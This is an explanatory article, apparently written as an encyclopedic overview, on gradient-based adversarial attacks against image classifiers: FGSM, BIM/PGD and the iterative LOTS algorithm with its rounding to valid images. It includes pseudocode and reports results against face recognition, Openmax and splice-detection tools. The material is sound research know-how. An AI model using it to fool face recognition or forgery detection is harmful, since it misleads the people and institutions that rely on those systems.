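# Step-and-adjust adversarial attacks: gradient steps on continuous pixels, rounded to valid images

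## Pixels, gradients and adversarial perturbations

A step-and-adjust attack slightly changes a digital image so that an image classifier, a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, mislabels it. Like many attacks on classifiers, it makes small repeated moves that each push the classifier's output a little further towards a wrong answer. Its particular feature is that it makes these moves on a temporary image, the working copy, whose pixel values may be fractional, and rounds the working copy to whole numbers to get the output image, which an ordinary file can store. The name comes from iterative LOTS, an attack that Rozsa, Günther and Boult published in 2016 and 2017. Most of the founding results on the subject date from between 2016 and 2021.

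### Stored pixels and computed pixels

An ordinary digital picture is a table of whole numbers. *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)* (Adler, Boutell and colleagues, 2025) describes the image behind every PNG file as a rectangular array of pixels, each with one unsigned integer for red, one for green, one for blue and sometimes one for opacity. At the usual depth of eight bits, each integer is a byte from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum). PNG also permits 16 bits, which gives 65,536 levels instead of 256, but step-and-adjust attacks assume eight.

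A grey level is one unit on the 0 to 255 scale, even in colour images. An image is valid if every value is a whole number from 0 to 255. In this field's formulas, "pixel" usually means one of these values, so a colour image of 299 by 299 points, with three values per point, has 268,203 pixels.

PNG compression is lossless, so a valid image can be recovered exactly from the file. Any loss happens earlier, when the source image is converted to integers. Adler and colleagues note that this conversion may lose information, and they place it outside the PNG standard's scope. Whoever writes the software has to decide which byte to store for a pixel value of 120.4.

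Pixels are treated as continuous because classifiers compute with floating-point numbers rather than bytes. *Transforming images, videos, boxes and more* explains that PyTorch, a widely used software library, converts bytes to floating-point numbers by mapping the range 0 to 255 onto 0 to 1. This divides each value by 255, so one grey level becomes 1/255, or about 0.0039. A typical PyTorch pipeline then subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation, which is 0.229 for red. After this step, one grey level in the red channel is about 0.017.

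Papers report pixel changes on different scales. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) limits how far an attack may move any pixel to 0.3 on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and to 8 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The MNIST limit is on the 0 to 1 scale and equals 76.5 grey levels. The CIFAR-10 limit is already in grey levels, so it is much smaller than the MNIST limit.

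Once an image is represented as floating-point numbers, a program can set a pixel to 0.4719, which is 120.33 grey levels. The classifier can process this value, but an 8-bit file cannot store it. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) defines one set for the valid images, which form a grid with a spacing of 1/255, and another for all images whose pixels take any value from 0 to 1. Most attacks search the second, continuous set, of which the grid is a vanishingly small part.

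### Adversarial examples and the gradient

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image that differs almost imperceptibly from one the classifier labels correctly, yet receives a different label. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. This range excludes impossible brightness values but allows any fraction. They found such images for every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

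Random changes are far less harmful than adversarial ones, because the direction of a change matters much more than its size. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, made the digits barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a typical size of 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a specific label chosen beforehand, which is harder, and how much harder depends on the label. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them similar. They considered it uninteresting to make a network mistake one breed of sled dog for another, so one of their attacks targeted the class to which the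 network assigned the lowest probability.

All of these are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. Szegedy and colleagues found that images made to fool one network often fool another trained separately, so an attacker without this knowledge can make images that fool a substitute network and try them on the target.

White-box access gives the attacker the gradient of a loss J(x, y), which measures how badly the classifier does on image x if the right label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to y. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels.

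The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is a list with one number per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter and the others stay fixed. A single backward pass through the network (backpropagation) computes the whole list. If three pixels have gradient (0.6, −0.3, 0.2) per grey level, brightening the first by one level raises the loss by roughly 0.6, and darkening the second by one level raises it by roughly 0.3. On the 0 to 1 scale, where one unit is 255 grey levels, the same gradient is (153, −76.5, 51). The signs are the same on both scales, which made the earliest fast attack easy to use.

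### The size of a perturbation

The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the attacked image and the original, and distortion is its size. Two norms, or ways of measuring size, are common in the literature. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change in any single entry.

Suppose an attack changes three pixels by (2, −1, 2) grey levels. The L2 norm is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3 and the L-infinity norm is 2, both in grey levels. Dividing by 255 converts the perturbation and both norms to the 0 to 1 scale, where the perturbation is (0.0078, −0.0039, 0.0078), the L2 norm is 0.0118 and the L-infinity norm is 0.0078. Distortion means the L2 norm unless another norm is named.

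When every value in an image changes by the same amount, the L2 norm of the change grows with the size of the image, but the L-infinity norm does not. If all 268,203 values in a 299 by 299 colour image move by one grey level, the L-infinity norm is 1 grey level and the L2 norm is 518 grey levels, or 2.03 on the 0 to 1 scale. An L2 figure is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the image.

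Szegedy and colleagues avoided this by dividing the sum of squares by the number of pixels before taking the root, so their figures are root-mean-square changes, not L2 norms. Their reported average of 0.0065 for AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, corresponds to about 1.7 grey levels per pixel. Multiplying such a figure by the square root of the number of pixels, which is 28 for MNIST, converts it to an L2 norm.

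Neither norm is a good measure of what people notice. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and use the norms because earlier work did. Zhang and colleagues doubt that more elaborate similarity measures solve the problem.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search for a smallest perturbation with a single formula:

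x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here ∇J is the gradient with respect to the pixels, the sign function turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0, and ε is the budget, the most any pixel may move. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes a single sign step, which shifts every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the same amount.

The formula follows from treating the loss as a linear function of the pixels. A perturbation then raises the loss by the sum, over all pixels, of gradient times change. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the sum is largest when each pixel changes by exactly ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. With the gradient (0.6, −0.3, 0.2) and a budget of one grey level, the perturbation is (1, −1, 1) and the predicted rise is 1.1. Linearity also explains why such small changes can have a large effect. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude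 m, the output shifts by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even when ε is fixed.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, or 64 grey levels, a simple classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the digits attacked with this method, and a stronger neural network mislabelled 89.4%. In their best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph. They used ε = 0.007, which they describe as the smallest step of an 8-bit image. This is larger than 0.0039, the smallest step on a 0 to 1 scale, because GoogLeNet converts pixels to a different scale.

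For a targeted attack, the sign in front of ε flips. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the target label and changes the pixels to reduce that loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both this rule and the untargeted one, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) still gives the untargeted formula in its 2014 form. In practice, the attack must then clip the result, replacing any value beyond the permitted range with the nearest permitted one. For example, a pixel at 250 that moves up by 8 would reach 258, so the attack sets it to 255.

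### Many steps: BIM and PGD

Kurakin and colleagues applied the sign step repeatedly, with a small step size α, and computed a fresh gradient each time:

x₀ = x,  xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ, y)))

They called this the basic iterative method (BIM); others call it I-FGSM. The clipping now keeps each pixel both between 0 and 255 and within ε of its original value. With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 250 can range from 242 to 255, and one that starts at 100 can range from 92 to 108.

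"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" sets the step size α to one grey level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. This gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. With these settings and a whole-number budget, an attack that starts from a valid image produces a valid image at every step without rounding.

Mądry and colleagues built projected gradient descent (PGD) around the same update. Projection means moving to the nearest permitted point, which for an L-infinity budget is the same as clipping. Zhang and colleagues treat BIM and PGD as two names for one method. In practice, the two differ in where they start. Mądry and colleagues begin from a random point within the budget and sometimes run the attack again from other random points.

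PGD also has an L2 version, which steps along the gradient itself, divided by its L2 norm so that the step has a fixed length. If the resulting perturbation exceeds the budget, projection shrinks every component by the same factor. For example, with an L2 budget of 2 grey levels, a perturbation of (2, −1, 2) becomes (1.33, −0.67, 1.33).

### Why small steps usually need less distortion

FGSM is exact for a linear model such as logistic regression. A neural network is only approximately linear, and only near the starting image, so a gradient computed there may point the wrong way further out. For example, suppose that moving two pixels by a and b grey levels changes the loss by 2a + b − ab, and that the label flips once the loss has risen by 5.

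The gradient at the start is (2, 1), so FGSM raises both pixels by ε. The loss changes by 3ε − ε², which never exceeds 2.25, too little to flip the label at any budget. BIM, with steps of one grey level, also starts by raising both pixels, to (1, 1). The gradient there is (1, 0), so the second step raises only the first pixel, to (2, 1). The gradient is then (1, −1), so the third step raises the first pixel and returns the second to its starting value, reaching (3, 0). The loss has now risen by 6, which flips the label.

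Carlini and Wagner measured the effect on real classifiers by searching for the smallest ε at which each method succeeded. The table gives the average L-infinity distortion on the 0 to 1 scale, with grey levels in brackets, followed by the success rate.

| Task | FGSM | Iterated sign steps |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random target | 0.26 (66), 42% | 0.19 (48), 100% |
| CIFAR-10, random target | 0.029 (7.4), 51% | 0.014 (3.6), 100% |
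| ImageNet, random target | 0.064 (16), 2% | 0.01 (2.6), 99% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.004 (1), 100% | 0.004 (1), 100% |

The averages cover only successful attacks. FGSM's figures for random targets therefore leave out the images on which it failed, and probably make it look more effective than it is.

The last row is the reason for saying "usually". If a single grey level is enough to produce some wrong label, the gradient has no room to change between steps, so extra steps gain nothing. Mądry and colleagues also observed that for small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD produce similar images. At a budget of 8 grey levels, PGD was stronger. A CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attacks kept an accuracy of 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20.

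Making the single step larger does not make FGSM as effective as the iterated attacks. In the ImageNet tests of Kurakin and colleagues, FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy at the smallest budget they tried, 2 grey levels, but barely reduced it further until the budget reached 32. Beyond that, accuracy fell towards zero, but the noise was also destroying the picture for human viewers. The iterated attacks produced finer perturbations and fooled the classifier more often, but they needed a gradient computation for every step.

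### Where the fractions come from

BIM's step of one grey level keeps pixels at whole numbers, but even a slightly different step can produce fractional values. Carlini and Wagner fixed the step at 1/256 on the 0 to 1 scale when they re-implemented the method, which is 0.996 of a grey level. Mądry and colleagues used a step of 0.01 on MNIST, or 2.55 grey levels, and a pixel that moves by their full budget of 76.5 grey levels lands exactly halfway between two storable values. A random start normally makes pixels fractional before the first step.

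Steps that follow the gradient itself almost always produce fractional pixel values. For example, suppose three pixels have values 120, 64 and 200, and the gradient is the one used earlier, (0.6, −0.3, 0.2), whose L2 norm is 0.7. A step one grey level long moves the pixels to 120.86, 63.57 and 200.29. The nearest valid image is (121, 64, 200), so rounding removes two of the three changes.

Gradient steps produce fractional pixel values, but the image file stores only whole numbers, so the attack needs a rule for when and how to round. It could round at this point and continue from the valid image, or keep the fractions and round only at the end. It could also round the second pixel down to 63 because the gradient favours a darker value there.

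## The step-and-adjust algorithm and its first results

Iterative LOTS keeps fractional pixel values in its working copy throughout. It makes a new output image after every step, and tests only the output image on the system under attack.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) first described the method in a preprint, *Exploring LOTS in Deep Neural Networks*, and presented it at a biometrics conference as *LOTS about attacking deep features* (2017). In the conference paper, LOTS stands for "layerwise origin-target synthesis". *Adversarial Robustness* (2017), by the same three authors, applies the method to a different problem and expands the acronym as "logits optimized targeting system".

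### Steering an image by its features

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called the image's feature vector at that layer. In a classifier, the last layers turn features into one score per class (the logits), then use a function called softmax to turn the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Many systems never use these last layers. A face recognition system, for example, often uses a network only to extract features, which it compares with stored feature vectors of enrolled people. It can then recognise people who were not in the network's training data.

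FGSM, BIM and PGD need a class label to compute their loss. LOTS needs only a target feature vector t. If f(x) is the feature vector of image x at the chosen layer, the loss is half the squared Euclidean distance between the two:

J(x) = ½ ‖t − f(x)‖²

The attack computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels and changes them in the opposite direction, which brings the features closer to the target. The factor ½ only simplifies the derivative. The target can be the feature vector of another image, an average over many images, or a list of numbers the attacker makes up. Sara Sabour and colleagues had already altered images so that their features resembled chosen ones, using the L-BFGS optimiser, but Rozsa and colleagues thought L-BFGS needed too much computation for wide use.

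By the chain rule, the gradient for a pixel is a sum over the features. Each term multiplies the feature's distance from its target by the rate at which the feature responds to the pixel. Take a toy network with three pixels and two features, in which brightening a pixel by one grey level always changes the features by these amounts:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in feature A | 0.02 | −0.005 | 0.005 |
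| Change in feature B | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Suppose all three pixels start at 100, feature A starts 2 below its target, and feature B starts 1 above its target. The gradient for pixel 1 is then (−2)(0.02) + (1)(−0.01) = −0.05. The same calculation gives 0.015 for pixel 2 and −0.005 for pixel 3. To approach the target, the attack should brighten pixels 1 and 3 and darken pixel 2.

### The algorithm line by line

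Iterative LOTS repeats this calculation in a short loop:

```
1  working copy w = original image;  output image y = original image
2  repeat until y succeeds, at most 500 times:
3      g = gradient of ½‖t − f(w)‖² with respect to the pixels of w
4      s = g / (largest absolute value in g)
5      w = w − s
6      clip every pixel of w to the range 0 to 255
7      y = w with every pixel rounded to the nearest whole number
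```

Line 1 makes both images identical to the original, which is a valid image.

Line 2 contains the test for success. For a classifier, the output image succeeds if its top class is the target. For a face recognition system that compares features, it succeeds if its features are close enough to the target person's. The attack applies this test only to the output image, not the working copy, so it may continue after the working copy has crossed the boundary if rounding has pushed the output image back.

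Line 3 computes the gradient at the working copy, so the fractional changes from earlier steps influence the next one. This takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. Keeping two images adds another forward pass, to test the output image.

Line 4, peak scaling, divides the gradient by its largest absolute component, so the most affected pixel moves by one grey level and, unlike in a sign step, the others move in proportion to their gradient components. Rozsa and colleagues scale the gradient to reach the target faster. In the toy network the largest component is 0.05, and the scaled gradient is (−1, 0.3, −0.1). Without scaling, pixel 1 would need about 20 steps to move by one grey level.

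Line 5 subtracts the scaled gradient, as in any targeted attack, and line 6 clips the result to the range 0 to 255.

Line 7 overwrites the output image but not the working copy, so the next step starts from the working copy's fractional values. In the toy network, both features approach their targets at the same relative rate, so the scaled gradient stays at (−1, 0.3, −0.1). The table shows the pixel values over six steps. Its last column shows a different algorithm, which replaces the working copy with the rounded image after every step.

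| Step | Working copy | Output image | If the rounded image replaced the working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (101, 99.7, 100.1) | (101, 100, 100) | (101, 100, 100) |
| 2 | (102, 99.4, 100.2) | (102, 99, 100) | (102, 100, 100) |
| 4 | (104, 98.8, 100.4) | (104, 99, 100) | (104, 100, 100) |
| 6 | (106, 98.2, 100.6) | (106, 98, 101) | (106, 100, 100) |

In the last column, pixels 2 and 3 never move because their changes of 0.3 and 0.1 round to zero, so each step starts from 100 again. With a separate working copy, these changes accumulate. After six steps, pixel 2 has moved by 1.8 grey levels, which rounds to 2, and pixel 3 by 0.6, which rounds to 1.

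### A limit on steps, not on distortion

Unlike BIM and PGD, iterative LOTS does not fix in advance how far any pixel may move. Its only limit is a cap of 500 steps, which Rozsa and colleagues introduced to save computing time. They count an attack that reaches the cap as a failure.

The cap limits distortion, but too loosely to be useful. No pixel moves by more than one grey level per step, so the L-infinity distortion after k steps is at most k grey levels. For 500 steps, this bound exceeds the whole range from black to white. Most pixels move much less than the bound allows, because only the pixel with the largest gradient moves a full level in each step, and that pixel may change from step to step.

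A success rate of nearly 100% is therefore less impressive here than it would be for BIM with a limit of 8 grey levels per pixel, because an attack without a limit could succeed by visibly changing the image. Judging iterative LOTS also requires knowing how much its images differ from the originals.

### PASS, a measure of visible similarity

Both 2017 papers measure this difference with the perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS). Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, designed it because norms can react strongly to changes that people overlook. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values, especially along sharp edges, yet to a viewer it is the same photograph. PASS therefore has two stages, alignment and comparison:

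PASS(x′, x) = SSIM(ψ(x′, x), x)

Here x is the original image and x′ is the attacked one. The function ψ aligns x′ with x by a homography, a transformation that can shift, rotate, stretch or tilt a flat picture. An algorithm searches for the homography that maximises the correlation between the two images. The structural similarity index (SSIM) then measures how similar the aligned images are.

SSIM compares the 11 by 11 pixel windows around each pixel in the two images by multiplying three terms. The brightness term is (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)/(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the windows' mean values and the constant C₁ prevents division by zero. Means of 100 and 102 give about 0.9998, so a slight overall brightening barely lowers SSIM. The contrast term has the same form but uses standard deviations. The structure term, (σ₁₂ + C₃)/(σ₁σ₂ + C₃), divides the covariance of the two windows by the product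 of their standard deviations, much like a correlation coefficient. SSIM is the average of these products over all pixels, and it equals 1 for identical images.

The structure and contrast terms make the score depend on where a perturbation falls. Faint noise on a smooth wall can lower both terms noticeably, while the same noise in dense foliage hardly affects them. This matches the common experience that noise is easier to see on a plain surface.

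The PASS implementation in *Adversarial Robustness* converts both images to greyscale, so a colour change that leaves the grey value the same does not lower the score. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult justify the measure with earlier research on human vision and did not run a viewing experiment of their own. They warn that the score at which a change becomes noticeable varies between datasets and networks.

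In their 2016 examples, they rejected one attacked photograph of a goldfish, with a PASS of 0.341, because it differed too much from the original, and accepted another with a PASS of 0.986. When they later selected ImageNet pictures for training, they kept only those with a PASS above 0.99.

### Twelve faces and 2,622 target identities

*LOTS about attacking deep features* tests the algorithm on VGG Face, a network that distinguishes 2,622 people. Rozsa and colleagues started from photographs of 12 people, mostly well-known actors. Six were among the network's identities (internal adversaries) and six were not (external adversaries). From each photograph, they targeted every other identity in turn, making about 2,600 attacks per face.

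The attacks targeted three face recognition systems. The end-to-end system uses the whole network and picks the identity with the highest score. The other two take a feature vector, called a face descriptor, from one of the network's later layers and compare it with a template, a reference descriptor stored for each person. One measures the Euclidean distance between the vectors, and the other measures the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them. Both accept a match when the distance is below a threshold, set so that one in 1,000 comparisons between different people is wrongly accepted.

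The end-to-end system appears twice because LOTS can work on different layers. In one setting, LOTS pushes the softmax output towards a vector with 1 for the target and 0 for everyone else. In the other, it pushes the face descriptor towards the target's template. The results below are for the six external faces, with PASS averaged over them.

| System | What LOTS adjusts | Success rate | Mean PASS |
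|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | Softmax output | 98.44% | 0.983 |
| End-to-end | Face descriptor | 98.28–98.32% | 0.987 |
| Euclidean distance | Face descriptor | 100% | 0.990 |
| Cosine distance | Face descriptor | 100% | 0.992 |

The cosine system was the easiest to fool. The attack reached every target against it and changed the images least. The cosine system was also more accurate than the Euclidean system at ordinary recognition, so an operator choosing between them by accuracy would pick the more vulnerable one.

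The differences in PASS are small. Rozsa and colleagues found a significant difference between every pair of settings (p < 0.00001), but they acknowledge that with thousands of targets, even slight differences are significant. The four settings also have different tests for success. In the end-to-end system, the target's score must exceed those of all other identities. In the distance systems, one distance must fall below a threshold the operator chooses. A stricter threshold would force the attack to move the features further and probably lower PASS. The ranking therefore holds for a false acceptance rate of one in 1,000, and it might differ at another rate.

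On the end-to-end system, the attack failed to reach between 41 and 45 identities per source face within 500 steps. These were largely the same identities for every source face. Rozsa and colleagues suggest that the network has trouble recognising these people even in ordinary photographs, so following the gradient does not lead the attack to them.

How visible the changes were depended on the source face. With the softmax target, images that started from Hugh Laurie had a mean PASS of 0.961, compared with 0.993 for Ewan McGregor. Rozsa and colleagues attribute this to how distinctive a face is, since an unusual face lies further from all the others and needs a larger change. Every internal face averaged below 0.99 in both end-to-end settings, so many of these images would have failed the cut-off that Rozsa, Rudd and Boult used for ImageNet, although that cut-off may not suit images of faces.

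Some face recognition systems also project the features into a triplet-loss embedding, where pictures of the same person lie closer together. Rozsa and colleagues could not attack this embedding because the projection for VGG Face was not public. They expected iterative LOTS to cause false matches there too, but left open whether the changes to the images would remain hard to see.

### Softmax against Openmax

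The experiments in *Adversarial Robustness* concern Openmax, a defence that Bendale and Boult introduced in 2016. A softmax classifier must assign one of its known classes to any input, even random noise. Openmax replaces the softmax layer and can also label an input "unknown". It represents each class by its mean activation vector, the average of the logits from correctly classified training images, and uses these averages to estimate whether a new image belongs to any known class. Bendale and Boult reported that it corrected or detected many adversarial images.

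Those images came from attacks on the ordinary softmax network. Attacks that differentiate the usual loss cannot target Openmax directly because it runs outside the network. But Openmax works on the logits, so LOTS can target it directly by moving them towards any chosen target.

Rozsa and colleagues used GoogLeNet, the ImageNet classifier from the earlier goldfish tests, once with softmax and once with Openmax. They attacked 12 images. Eight were photographs of subjects such as a bee, a marmot and a submarine, which both versions classified correctly. Two were artificial patterns that people cannot recognise but that softmax labelled "coral reef" and "coil". The last two were random noise, which softmax labelled "velvet" and "window screen". Openmax classified all four artificial images as unknown. They started from each image and targeted all 999 or 1,000 available classes.

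The study compares two kinds of target. One, the class aiming vector, is an invented set of logits with 100 for the target class and −100 for every other class. The other is the target class's mean activation vector, which Openmax also uses. The table gives unweighted averages of the published figures for each image.

| Network and target | Mean success, 12 images | Lowest and highest | Mean PASS, 8 photographs |
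|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, class aiming vector | 99.8% | 99.0–100% | 0.995 |
| Softmax, mean activation vector | 98.3% | 95.0–100% | 0.994 |
| Openmax, class aiming vector | 79.9% | 64.5–91.0% | 0.992 |
| Openmax, mean activation vector | 98.3% | 94.7–100% | 0.994 |

With the class aiming vector, Openmax stopped about a fifth of the attacks, and more than a third of those that started from the marmot. This is probably because logits of 100 and −100 are very different from those of a real image. Aiming for them raises the target's score without bringing the features near the class average, and Openmax checks how far the features are from that average. When the attack aimed at the average itself, the two networks were equally vulnerable.

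The statistical tests agree with these results, but they combine success rate and image quality, because Rozsa and colleagues gave each failed attack a PASS of 0 before comparing the networks. With the class aiming vector the difference was significant (p < 0.00001), and most of it must come from failures, because PASS among the successful attacks differed by only a few thousandths. With the mean activation vector they found no significant difference (p = 0.741). The study covers one network and 12 starting images, and the thousand or so attacks from the same image are not independent observations. Still, the gap between 80% and 98% is large and appears for every photograph.

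PASS depended heavily on the starting image. The two noise images scored 0.999 in all four settings, while the "coral reef" pattern scored only 0.946 to 0.960. SSIM's design helps explain the high scores, because adding a little noise to an image that is already noise barely changes its contrast or structure.

In one published example, Openmax recognised the original image as a stingray with 92.2% certainty. After the attack, Openmax labelled it "goldfish" with 28.9% certainty, and the altered image had a PASS of 0.998. Rozsa and colleagues got Openmax to label all 12 images "goldfish" in this way, with certainties from 6.2% to 36.7%. These certainties are low because the attack stops as soon as the target class leads.

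### Whether the fractional copy improves the images

Rozsa and colleagues keep a fractional working copy because, they say, it produces better adversarial quality. Neither of the 2017 papers reports an experiment without it. All their PASS values for iterative LOTS come from the full algorithm, so they don't show how much the working copy contributes. A simple test would be to repeat the attacks on the same images, replacing the working copy with the rounded image after each step, and compare success and PASS.

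The toy network does show how a benefit could arise. Its features start at a distance of √(2² + 1²) = 2.236 from the target. If the system accepts a match below 2.10, the attack succeeds after six steps, when the output image (106, 98, 101) is at a distance of 2.086 and has an L2 distortion of 6.40 grey levels. After the same number of steps, the algorithm that overwrites its working copy has reached (106, 100, 100), at a distance of 2.102, just above the threshold. It succeeds at the seventh step, with the image (107, 100, 100) and a distortion of 7.00.

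Only pixel 1 changes in that second version, although small changes to the other two would help. If the attack rounded the working copy after every step and the gradient kept its proportions, a pixel whose gradient is less than half the largest one would never move under peak scaling. A photograph may have many thousands of such pixels, so the saving could be larger than the 9% in this example. In a real network, however, the gradient changes from step to step, and a three-pixel calculation cannot predict the size of the effect. The claim is plausible, but no later study seems to have tested it for iterative LOTS.

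### Whether the perturbations are the smallest possible

In *Adversarial Robustness*, Rozsa and colleagues make the stronger claim that, because the attack stops at the first success, its images contain the "smallest possible perturbations" that produce the desired label. Stopping early avoids needless distortion, as the low certainties for the goldfish images confirm, but it doesn't guarantee that the perturbations are the smallest possible.

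The toy network provides a counterexample. The attack stops at (106, 98, 101), with a distortion of 6.40. The image (106, 99, 100) is also valid and would succeed, since it lies at a distance of 2.095 from the target, and its distortion is only 6.08. The attack never tries it because the loop ends once the output image passes the test, and the algorithm doesn't check whether some of the changes were unnecessary.

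An earlier method from the same group, by Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, did refine its result. They computed one direction and moved the image along it in growing steps until the label changed, then repeatedly halved the last interval to find the nearest image that still changed the label. All their images had whole-number pixels. They too wrote of the smallest possible perturbation, but they meant the smallest along that one direction. Iterative LOTS recomputes the direction at every step, which can lead to a better adversarial image, but it omits the final search.

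The result also depends on the target features. A class covers a region of feature space, and some parts are easier to reach from a given image than others. LOTS moves toward whichever point the attacker chooses, such as the features of any sample of the target class. *JMA* (2024) presents a newer targeted attack that instead searches for the target point the image can reach with the least perturbation. In the Openmax study, the same photographs on the softmax network had slightly different PASS values with the class aiming vector and with the mean activation vector, so the two sets of perturbations cannot both be the smallest possible.

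Iterative LOTS returns the first successful output image on one particular path. This image is usually close to the original, as the PASS values show, but how close its perturbation is to the true minimum is unknown.

### Later uses of iterative LOTS

Researchers have since used LOTS mainly to attack systems that rely on features and to compare with newer attacks. Most of these researchers kept its loss and peak scaling, but few kept the repeated rounding.

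Rozsa, Zhong and Boult (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning-Based Splice Localization*, adapted the attack to image forensics. A splice is a region pasted into a photograph from another photograph. The tools they attacked cut a picture into hundreds or thousands of patches, extract features from each, and mark the patches whose features stand out. There is no single loss to differentiate because a separate statistical procedure makes the final decision. The adapted attack moves the features of all patches towards the average of the authentic ones, so that the pasted region no longer stands out. It combines the gradients of overlapping patches into one gradient for the whole image and applies peak scaling to the result.

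The largest change per step was 5 grey levels instead of 1, and the attack always ran for 50 steps. Rozsa, Zhong and Boult chose the larger change because there were fewer steps and because it made the attack less likely to get stuck in a local optimum. They then selected the image whose patches were closest to the target on average, rounded it and saved it. This version rounds only once, after selecting among fractional images, and doesn't check whether the selected image is still the best one after rounding.

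It nevertheless weakened all three tools they tested. The F1 score, which is 1 when a tool marks exactly the spliced pixels, fell as follows on two collections of spliced photographs:

| Tool | Columbia, before and after | DSO-1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| EXIF-SC | 0.911 → 0.696 | 0.568 → 0.350 |
| SpliceRadar | 0.785 → 0.583 | 0.690 → 0.362 |
| Noiseprint | 0.816 → 0.748 | 0.800 → 0.573 |

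Even a perfect attack would not reduce these scores to zero. A tool that declared every pixel of the Columbia pictures authentic would still score 0.570, and the attack on SpliceRadar brought its score close to that. On average, the most altered pixel changed by 9 to 25 grey levels, depending on the tool and the collection, more than the limit of 8 that Mądry and colleagues set for CIFAR-10. Rozsa, Zhong and Boult describe the changes as imperceptible, but they report norms and sample pictures rather than PASS scores.

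LOTS has performed less well as a comparison attack. In *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers that represent each class by a pattern of +1 and −1 across many outputs, so an attacker has to change several outputs at once. Their attack, which balances distortion against progress on the individual outputs, outperformed both LOTS and an adapted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, especially when the patterns were long. In forensics, *Attacking Image Splicing Detection and Localization Algorithms Using Synthetic Traces* (2022) reports that an attack based on synthetic forensic traces outperformed LOTS, FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's method. Neither result isolates the effect of rounding, because the attacks also differ in their losses and search methods.

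The most recent use of LOTS, in *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026), is to explain a network's decisions rather than to attack it. Zhang and Günther run the loop to change the network's output, take the absolute difference between the changed image and the original, and blur it into a map. The brightest areas of the map are those the algorithm changed most, which they interpret as the areas that matter most to the network's decision.

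*FAME* keeps the original step of 1/255, or one grey level, and the original 500 steps. Fewer steps would often have been enough. In the paper's tests on ImageNet photographs, the maps became stable after roughly 75 to 200 steps, and steps beyond 300 mainly highlighted the background. With 500 steps, explaining 700 pairs of faces took 2,116 seconds, compared with 366 for Grad-CAM, a common method that needs only one backward pass per map. The update formula doesn't include rounding. None is needed, because the method outputs a map and the changed image doesn't have to be saved as a valid file.

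## How scaling the gradient affects speed and visibility

Peak scaling, the rule in iterative LOTS, is one of several ways to turn a gradient into a step. A gradient gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest, but the attacker must still choose how far to move and whether to change weakly influential pixels as much as strongly influential ones. These choices affect how many steps the attack takes and how visible the changes to the image are.

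### Five ways to turn a gradient into a step

Suppose three pixels have the gradient (0.0040, −0.0010, 0.0002) per grey level. A raw step moves each pixel by its gradient component times a fixed multiplier. A sign step moves every pixel equally far. An L2-normalised step divides the gradient by its L2 norm, which gives every step the same Euclidean length, and peak scaling divides it by its largest absolute component. With a multiplier of 1 for the raw step and a unit of one grey level for the others, the results are:

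| Rule | Step, in grey levels | L2 size | L-infinity size | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | (0.0040, −0.0010, 0.0002) | 0.0041 | 0.0040 | 0.000017 |
| Sign | (1, −1, 1) | 1.732 | 1 | 0.00520 |
| L2-normalised | (0.969, −0.242, 0.048) | 1 | 0.969 | 0.00413 |
| Peak-scaled | (1, −0.25, 0.05) | 1.032 | 1 | 0.00426 |

The last column is the first-order estimate, which is each pixel's gradient times its change, summed over all pixels. An attack that lowers a loss subtracts the step instead of adding it, which only flips the sign of the figures.

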